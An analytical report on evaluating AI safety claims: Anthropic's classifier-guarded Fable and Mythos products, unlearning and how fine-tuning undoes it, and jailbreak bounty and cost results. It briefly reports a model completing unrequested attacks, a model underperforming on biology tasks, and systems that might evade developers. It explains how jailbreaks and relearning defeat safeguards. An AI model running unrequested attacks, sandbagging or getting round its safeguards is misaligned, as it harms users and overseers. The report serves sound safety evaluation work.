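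If the limit had been hidden, outsiders couldn't have done most of the inspection described above. A customer who got poor help with a training system couldn't have told whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had reduced it. An independent evaluator using the public product could have underestimated the model without knowing it. And if Anthropic had used fine-tuning, some requests would have run on slightly different weights, even though the two products supposedly shared one model.

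Developers have a security reason to hide a limit, since attackers can learn from each notice which requests trigger it. A developer that finds this reason convincing could still disclose the triggers to auditors and tell evaluators when a limit had affected their results.

### What changed in version 5.1

Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) confirms that they too have identical weights. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards.

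Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of trials on the Firefox test, about six times Opus 4.8's rate. If Anthropic made Opus 5 the fallback, a flagged request could get a much stronger answer even if Fable 5.1's classifiers stayed the same, unless Opus 5's own safeguards stopped it.

The safeguards also affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, TechSpot lists scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Since the two have the same weights, the gap presumably reflects the safeguards, apart from any random variation between runs. Anyone who took the lower score as a measure of the model's ability would underestimate it.

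Mythos 5.1 is open to vetted users in the life sciences, and Anthropic said it would soon add vetted cybersecurity users. Every Claude Enterprise customer can also reach the model through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. These customers don't get direct access to the model, so the product's narrow design is an important part of what restricts them. A list of access tiers that covered only chat and the API would leave out this route.

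### Which configuration each test used

Anthropic says in both system cards that it chose whether to test Fable or Mythos based on context, and that choice determines what conclusions each result can support.

| Test | Configuration | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability, both releases | Mythos with safeguards off | What the weights can do |
| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks, June | Fable 5, and a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | How well the classifiers hold, partly on another model |
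| Biology red teaming, both releases | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | Ability without trained refusal, in closely related weights |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons, both releases | Final version of Mythos | What the released weights can do |
| Harmful requests, September | Final weights without the additional production safeguards | Trained refusal, sometimes with system instructions |

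The last row is the easiest to misread because, in that part of the September card, "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai with a near-final system prompt, and "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API with no system prompt. The extra safeguards that distinguish the two products were off in both. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but the results do not show how Fable 5.1 performs with all its safeguards on.

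The name "Mythos 5.1" has a similar problem. Anthropic describes the model as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The first description fits the version Anthropic tested for cyber ability, and the second fits the version vetted customers can use. Anthropic also says it ran all the evaluations in its catastrophic-risk section on the final Mythos 5.1, but a few pages later it says red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only version.

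These discrepancies may not change any conclusion. In June, Anthropic expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, though it had not compared them directly. It also found that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect insignificant, but the scores could slightly understate what the model can do as a result.

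Fable 5's answers come from two models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so testing either one alone would not show how the product behaves or what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges this in its assessment of whether Fable 5 might act against its users' or developers' intentions, treating the product's overall behaviour as a mixture of the two models' behaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI has also set different limits for different users of a single model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding...* (September 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that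 only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

When a user asks for an exploit, Anthropic's app gives whatever help Opus 4.8 will provide, while the public version of Astra refuses. That refusal gives the user less help, but it is no better evidence that the model lacks the ability. The Next Web described a more informative test in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and in 29.2% of the simulated runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested.

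Google announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 with restricted initial access, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, October 2026). To judge a later general release, a reader would also need to know whether it came with classifiers or a weaker fallback model.

### What a developer can claim about such a product

Anthropic can claim that Fable 5 hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 in its apps, and that the safeguards flagged nearly every attempt at ExploitBench. It can also claim that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8, if it states that this applies only to attackers whose requests trigger the classifiers and who have no access to Mythos 5 or to the weights. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

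Anthropic can't claim that the model behind Fable 5 is unable to write exploits, because the same weights did so in most of the Firefox trials. The launch post describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". That claim can only cover one configuration at one time, since Anthropic can change the classifiers, the fallback model and the access rules without changing the weights.

For biological weapons, Anthropic makes a restriction argument and an inability argument about the same weights. It treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, so its safety case there depends on classifiers, access controls and protection against theft. For novel weapons, it argues that the model cannot replace the rare experts such a project would need. If that is right, it applies to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would apply to a stolen copy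 until somebody trained it further.

The inability claim is narrow. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve its chances of developing a novel weapon. It also considers the judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and it added broader biology classifiers to Fable 5 because of these concerns. But it concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

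## Testing whether a capability has been removed

A model may give the same wrong answers about virology whether its knowledge of the subject has been removed or only suppressed. To tell which has happened, researchers train the altered model a little further on virology and measure how quickly the ability returns.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals, both called "machine unlearning". A developer may want to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's weights, or to suppress particular content in its outputs. In its terminology, removal applies only to identifiable pieces of data, such as a paper on designing viruses, and the surest method is to train a new model without them. Suppression includes output filters and system prompts, which leave the weights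 unchanged, and extra training that steers a model away from a subject.

Suppressing an output may leave the underlying information in the model's weights, where it can still affect what the model produces. Even after information is removed, a model may still produce the unwanted output by generalising from the remaining data. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas learned only from images with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey.

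A safety claim is about what a model can do, so a developer who reports deleting certain papers still has to show which abilities the model has lost. Retraining without the papers is usually too expensive for today's largest models, so the practical options are to filter the data before the first training run or to alter the finished model.

### How unlearning alters a finished model

To make a model unlearn a subject, a developer assembles a forget set of texts about it and a retain set of texts whose content the model should keep. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. Developers usually measure this with loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

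The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and makes the forget texts less and less likely. It has no natural stopping point and tends to damage the model's other abilities. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It treats the forget texts as answers that human raters disliked, and it minimises the average over those texts of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives to a text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β controls how sharply the brake comes on. Compared with gradient ascent, this formula multiplies the push on each text by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the push is just as strong. With β set to 1, it drops to 18% of that strength once a text has become ten times less likely, and to 0.2% once the text is a thousand times less likely.

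Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the network. As a model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c, and trains the model to minimise the average over the forget texts of

Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the representation of token t and the sum runs over the tokens in the text. A second term holds the representations of the retain texts in place. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up, and the model answers badly.

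Neither formula accounts for further training of the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of unlearning to this omission. Fine-tuning changes the weights along a gradient, the direction that most improves the model's predictions. Lowering a model's current score on a subject doesn't necessarily shrink the gradient that new texts on the subject produce. Li, Wang and colleagues construct two models that have identical outputs but learn the forbidden subject at different speeds.

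Another experiment used a small model that had never learned a set of facts about 20 fictitious authors. Unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, were applied to the model using some of the facts, and it was then fine-tuned on others. On a measure of how readily the model reproduces the right answers, fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score from 0.032 to 0.257 and the NPO version's from 0.112 to 0.326. RMU's score was less than a third of NPO's before fine-tuning and about four fifths of it afterwards, so most of RMU's apparent relative advantage disappeared.

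### The relearning test

The meaning of a relearning test's result depends on what evaluators train the model on, what they measure afterwards, and what they count as recovery.

Deeb and Roger introduced an influential design in 2024, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. The tester divides the facts in the forget set into a larger group T and a smaller group V, so that knowing the facts in T reveals as little as possible about those in V. The tester unlearns both groups, fine-tunes the model on T alone, and then asks about V. Since T contains almost nothing about V, a model that can now answer questions about V must have kept that knowledge in its weights. Deeb and Roger found that models treated with the leading methods of the time recovered more than 88%. Newer methods do better, but the design is still in use.

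Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, using a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in cyberattacks. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. After RMU it answered 28.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and after fine-tuning on T it was back to 54.6%. The share of the lost accuracy that came back is

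(54.6 − 28.7) / (57.6 − 28.7) ≈ 90%

With the most resistant combination of techniques, fine-tuning raised the score from 25.9% to 31.6%, recovering only about 18% of the loss. Before fine-tuning, the two models had shown almost equally little knowledge.

Another test measures how much fine-tuning it takes to recover the capability. The tester trains a reference model on unfiltered data and records its loss on held-out text about the forbidden subject. She then fine-tunes the altered model on similar text until its loss matches the reference model's, and counts the tokens used. Because the fine-tuning text covers the whole subject, this test can't distinguish knowledge that was hidden from knowledge that the fine-tuning taught afresh. This may not matter for a safety claim, since the attacker ends up with the ability either way.

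Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacked model exceeds an acceptable level of the forbidden ability and remains useful for ordinary work. The first condition suits a safety case better than the convenient test of matching the reference model, because a model might become dangerous well before it recovers everything. The second condition is more questionable. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that ruin the rest of the model, partly because a high score may then come from fitting the attacker's own data. But someone who wants help with one weapon may not care whether the model can still do other work, so a developer who adopts this condition should explain why it fits the attacker in question.

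The tester also has to try hard, as in any elicitation. In the token-counting experiments described below, the researchers searched for the training settings that brought each model back to parity fastest. A tester who used the same settings for every method could make a weak method look strong.

### Unlearning that survives more fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues and *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) give similar explanations of why unlearning is so easy to undo. A model's representations vary much more along some directions than others. The high-variance directions mostly carry material that the forget texts share with ordinary text, such as common words and broad terms like "virus". The content specific to the forbidden subject lies mainly in the low-variance directions. Earlier methods made most of their changes in the high-variance directions, which damaged general abilities,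 and fine-tuning on related text restored those directions first. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change in the high-variance directions.

Sondej and colleagues' method, RepSelect, damps the high-variance directions before each change to the weights. They tested it on three models with roughly 8 to 16 billion weights, trying to unlearn hazardous biology, hazardous cyber knowledge, facts about real people, and the tendencies to give abusive answers about animals and to flatter users. They held every method to the same limit on disruption to ordinary text, then attacked each model by training it for ten passes over a held-out set of similar examples. For each model they recorded the pass at which the attacker did best.

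In all 15 combinations of model and subject, RepSelect left a drop in the probability of the unwanted answer that was 4 to 40 times as large as the drop left by the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. For Llama 3.1 8B and biology, fine-tuning raised the probability only from 0.017 to 0.033. An attacker who tried to exploit knowledge of the method did slightly worse, reaching 0.023.

These results show that changes to a finished model can be much more durable than they were in 2024. They don't show how much training recovery would take, since "4 to 40 times" compares what was left after a fixed amount of training. For biology, the attacker had 282 training examples, and an attacker with a library of textbooks might get further. The results were also weaker for tendencies than for knowledge. On the animal-abuse set, the probability of each token in the unwanted answer ended up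 only 13% below the original model's. That compounds to a reduction of about 99.9% over a 50-token answer, but only for that exact wording. A user could still get an equally abusive answer in other words.

The two groups' agreement is also less independent than it looks, because the best results in Xiao and colleagues' paper build on an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang.

### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

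Instead of removing a capability after training, a developer can filter the subject out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, some of them on data without the documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they filtered individual tokens, either by letting the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them (loss masking) or by replacing them with a placeholder (token removal).

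Filtering worked better as the models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each model matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, which they treated as the leading example of unlearning. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

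Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was substantially worse at medical text than the filtered models, so a test without relearning would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. During fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This suggests that fine-tuning restored access to knowledge the RMU model still had, while the filtered models had to learn it.

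The 7,000-fold figure describes how much filtering held back learning during pretraining, not how hard the capability was to relearn afterward. In the relearning test, the best filtering method beat RMU by a factor of 13.

Other researchers have found the same advantage at a larger scale. Rathi and Radford report that O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered with a blocklist, and that this filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than the best safeguards added after training.

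Distillation may achieve something similar for a finished model. The developer first makes the model unlearn the subject, then trains a new network from scratch to imitate its outputs. The new network copies the visible behaviour, so knowledge that stayed hidden in the old weights should not carry over. According to Rathi and Radford, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a network can match one trained only on harmless data. However, Sondej and colleagues put the expense on the order of pretraining the model again.

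*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of the training text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on a selection of the removed documents. Gradient ascent directly pushes the model away from medicine, whereas filtering only withholds medical text. Glarou and Jaggi think gradient ascent may do less damage here than in a finished model because ordinary training continues alongside it and keeps reinforcing useful predictions.

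### Turning token counts into a cost ratio

Glarou and Jaggi counted how many PubMed tokens each of their largest models needed to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. Their largest models had 1.03 billion weights.

| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
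| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

The ratio between two methods is the number of tokens needed to undo one divided by the number needed to undo the other. For suppression and document filtering, the ratio is 2.09 / 0.10 = 20.9 using the rounded counts and 20.36 using Glarou and Jaggi's unrounded counts. Since all the ratios in the last column have the same denominator, a reader can compare other pairs by dividing one ratio by another. Suppression takes 20.36 / 1.47, or about 14 times, as many tokens to undo as RMU, and 20.36 / 2.16, or about 9 times, as many as token filtering.

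Ratios from different papers can't be multiplied together. Rathi and Radford found that token removal was 13 times as hard to undo as RMU. Multiplying 13 by 9 would suggest that suppression is over 100 times as hard to undo as RMU, but the direct comparison gives 14. This is probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU on top of a filtered model, while Rathi and Radford treated it as an alternative to filtering. RMU was also easier to undo than document filtering in one paper and harder in the other. The papers also differ in model size and in how much text was filtered out.

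The ratio can also hide how small the token budgets are in absolute terms. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, 2.09 million tokens is about 1.6 million words, or about 16 books. The budget for document filtering alone is less than one book. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small, with the larger one about 0.010% of the pretraining tokens.

An attacker also pays for more than tokens. Suppose that finding the texts and setting up the training costs $2,000, and that training costs $5 per million tokens. Undoing document filtering would then cost $2,000.50 and undoing suppression $2,010.45, about 0.5% more, despite the 20-fold difference in tokens. These prices are invented, but the totals will be similarly close whenever fixed costs dominate. The token ratio is a better guide to the difference in cost when suitable text is scarce, because the attacker then has to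 work to obtain each additional page.

Parity on PubMed text may not mean parity on medical tasks either. Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past parity on PubMed text, to 0.08% of pretraining, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. But by then it did no worse than the token-filtered model, so the ninefold advantage in tokens was gone.

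### Limits of the evidence

The models in the pretraining experiments are small. The largest in the two medical studies had 1.8 billion weights, and a model of that size knows little medicine even without filtering, so a filtered model doesn't need much medical knowledge to match its loss. In larger models, the effects of filtering or suppression could be easier or harder to undo. As Glarou and Jaggi's models grew ninefold, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, while the number needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold. They caution that these trends may not extend to larger models or to knowledge that is actually hazardous.

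The experiments are also better evidence about removing knowledge than about removing skills. A developer can label texts about medicine and exclude them from training, but there is no comparable set of texts to exclude for persuasion or for working patiently through a technical problem. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could erase such skills without damaging the model's general reasoning. This is a particular problem for cyber risk, since finding flaws in software is closely related to writing and repairing it. A model's forgetting the answers to a set of multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it could not carry out an attack.

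Users can also make up for removed knowledge by pasting the missing information into the prompt, and Bogen and colleagues note that common safety evaluations don't check for this. Good results on tests that put worked examples in the prompt can give false reassurance. After RepSelect, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.001 on biology questions even with five worked examples, compared with 0.517 for the original model. The examples came from a separate set of questions, so they did not supply the missing facts. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would also score far more than 0.001, so the altered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. To test whether supplied information restores the capability, evaluators could put a relevant textbook chapter in the prompt and ask questions that the chapter helps to answer.

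A model may also rebuild missing knowledge from what remains. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, though a formula alone doesn't enable anyone to make the molecule. Deleting all high-school chemistry would prevent this, but the model would then be useless for chemistry homework. Small remnants in the training data can also be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short quotations in English documents. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also accidentally bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

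Removing one ability often damages others. When Xiao and colleagues used RMU to unlearn hazardous biology, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. RepSelect kept the score within one or two percentage points of the original. In the pretraining studies, most of the damage was to biology, the subject closest to medicine. A developer therefore has to report unintended losses as well as intended ones. Heavy damage also weakens the evidence of removal, because a model that has become worse at everything can fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it still has that knowledge.

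### Whether removal supports inability

Clymer and colleagues class unlearning, in which they include both data filtering and later erasure, as a control measure alongside monitoring and isolation. They do so because they expect the developer to keep testing the system afterward. The developer would regularly fine-tune it on related questions and answers to see whether it had picked up the dangerous facts again, and if so, would reset its memory or erase the facts again. This routine works only while the developer holds every copy of the system, so it belongs with restrictions.

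Clymer and colleagues consider a system that keeps learning during deployment and might try to evade its developers. Even a very capable system may be unable to carry out some cyberattacks without knowing about the server's operating system. But many ways of evading control, such as persuading an employee to help, require no special knowledge. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate unlearning as a weak to moderate argument for safety and expect developers to combine it with other arguments.

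Pretraining filtering arguably deserves different treatment. If the filter worked, the weights don't contain the filtered knowledge, so a jailbreak can't bring it out and a stolen copy lacks it too. Filtering can therefore support an inability argument about customers with ordinary access to a product that can't look things up, provided the model also fails when those customers supply their own documents.

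The case that a capability has been removed is much weaker against an attacker who has the weights and a modest amount of text on the subject. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within about two million tokens. Filtering also counts as a control measure against that attacker, even though the developer intervened before training.

Scarce knowledge is the hardest case to classify. Medical articles are easy to find, but a developer might argue that nobody could collect enough text on a secret weapons process to teach it to a filtered model, and that anyone who did would already have the information the filtering was meant to withhold. This is a serious argument for filtering, but it is incomplete, because a model that has learned from the documents might explain them, fill the gaps between them and correct the attacker's mistakes. The developer would have to show that the attacker could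 not get this extra help or that it would be too small to matter.

### Wording a removal claim

To make a usable claim that a capability has been removed, a developer must state which ability is missing, which attacker they have in mind, and what resources that attacker would need to get the ability back. "We removed the model's medical knowledge" is too vague to check. The table shows how a developer could state each part, using Glarou and Jaggi's largest model as the example.

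| Part of the claim | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Medical knowledge" | Predicting held-out PubMed text as well as the same model trained on unfiltered data |
| Attacker | "Malicious actors" | Someone with the weights, PubMed articles and a free choice of training settings |
| Cost of recovery | "Robust to fine-tuning" | 2.09 million tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model |

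The claim should also list the conditions the developer didn't test. In this example, those would include models much larger than a billion weights and prompts that contain medical documents. If the product has web search or a document library, the developer needs to separately test the whole system with those tools switched on.

The best attack the researchers tried took 2.09 million tokens to recover the capability. This figure is an upper bound on the number of tokens needed, because a more skilled attacker might need fewer. The test therefore doesn't show that recovery takes "at least" 2.09 million tokens, and a developer who relies on the figure needs to leave a margin for attackers who are better at fine-tuning than its own testers.

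## Judging how well restrictions hold against jailbreaks

Developers of the most capable products rarely claim that the model itself has no dangerous abilities, so their safety arguments depend on restrictions that any customer can try to get past. A jailbreak that elicits a correct and dangerous answer refutes a claim that the model lacks the ability to give it, unless the attacker supplied the answer in the prompt. An argument based on restrictions can survive such a jailbreak, because a developer may accept that some requests will get through and still show that serious harm is unlikely.

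A jailbroken model's answers can also understate its ability. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. The size of the gap worried them because it suggested that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

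### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works for one question is a much smaller problem than one that works for a whole subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed answers. This in effect gives the attacker a model without safeguards. They focus on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

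Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, uses the term more loosely, for any added text that unlocks many different requests. A claim that no universal jailbreak was found therefore means little without the list of requests tested and the success rate required.

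### Anthropic's classifier tests

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put classifiers on both requests and answers. They invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. When the graders required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody obtained more than six answers.

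The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical system and tested it with automated evaluations. The model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. But the human testers had attacked the prototype, and the small increase in refusals was measured on the later system, so the study doesn't show both results for either system.

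Reports often give the results of jailbreak tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the rate falling from 86% to 4.4% over 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The rate is an average over whichever prompts the testers collected. A real attacker will drop the prompts that fail and keep using the ones that work, so their success rate may soon be much higher.

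Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran similar contests on later designs, using eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They divided the number of high-risk jailbreaks by the number of queries the testers sent.

| Design | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per thousand queries |
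|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| The same approach in two stages, to save computation | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The rate halves between the first row and the second, but the newer design's two jailbreaks are too few to be sure that it is better. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, a count of two is compatible with a true rate between about 0.001 and 0.032 per thousand (a 95% interval), which includes the older design's 0.0187. The two designs also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

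The standard for a successful jailbreak also changed. Four jailbreaks got the oldest design to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and one did the same to its replacement. Cunningham and colleagues report that no jailbreak in the bounty programme got the two-stage design to answer all eight with detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder to do. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

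Their final system adds a probe like the one in Fable 5. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to jailbreak it without getting answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 results because both figures describe the same system. The 0.05% can't be compared with the figure of under 5% for Fable 5, which counts sessions rather than requests and covers more subjects.

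### Tests of 2026 models

The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, though doing so now takes longer. According to the UK government, protection still varies across companies. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time some models held out rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had provided, including in longer, multi-step tasks (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The security vendor Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the institute's testing before launch, some of them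 developed within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full performance on public tests of offensive security, so these attacks didn't cause the loss of performance that Cunningham and colleagues had measured.

Accounts of how well Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks differ. Anthropic said at launch that its bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. CNAS, citing the model's system card, says the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. These accounts can both be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but the launch post alone gives a more reassuring impression than CNAS does.

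FAR.AI attacked four products with an automated toolkit built from known jailbreaks and estimated what an attacker using the same tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

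This result may differ from the institute's success against GPT-5.6 because the two groups faced different safeguards, as OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks the institute reported. The attackers also differed. FAR.AI's headline prices are for someone who puts in little effort, and it deliberately held some attacks back. With expert help, it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. A skilled team might therefore pay much less than $14,000.

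### Repeated attempts

Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.001 of getting past the filter, the filter stops 99.9% of attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 5,000 attempts, it is over 99%.

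The two-stage design above gives a more realistic value for q. Its testers found 0.0088 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, so q is about 0.0000088. Someone who sent 1,000 queries would have a little under a 1% chance of finding one, and someone who sent 100,000 would have about a 58% chance. Success is also more useful to the attacker here, because the jailbreak can be reused on other questions.

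Developers reply that attempts are not independent, because they respond while an attack is going on. They can ban the account, notice the pattern in their logs or retrain the classifier. The effect of bans is easy to calculate. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban. Then the chance of succeeding before the ban is

q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − 0.05)) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%

no matter how many attempts the attacker had planned. To get back to 63%, he would need about 50 accounts. Bans are therefore worth a lot if each new account requires a verified identity, and not much if it requires only an email address.

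Anthropic based its argument for launching Fable 5 on this reply. It expects some universal jailbreaks to exist and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Patching also depends on someone telling the developer about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

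Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. He learns from each refusal, so q may rise with each attempt. Once he has a working jailbreak, q jumps close to 1 until the developer blocks the jailbreak, and he can share it with other people. A developer that relies on bans and patches should therefore report how quickly it bans attackers and how long jailbreaks work before it fixes them. Without those times, a reader can't tell whether the real risk is above or below the formula's figure.

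### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

Jailbreaks differ so much that a count of them is a poor measure of danger. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

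| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people must steer it throughout | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
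| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, with capability gain setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A developer should still use its ordinary policies and security ratings to handle a jailbreak that scores zero.

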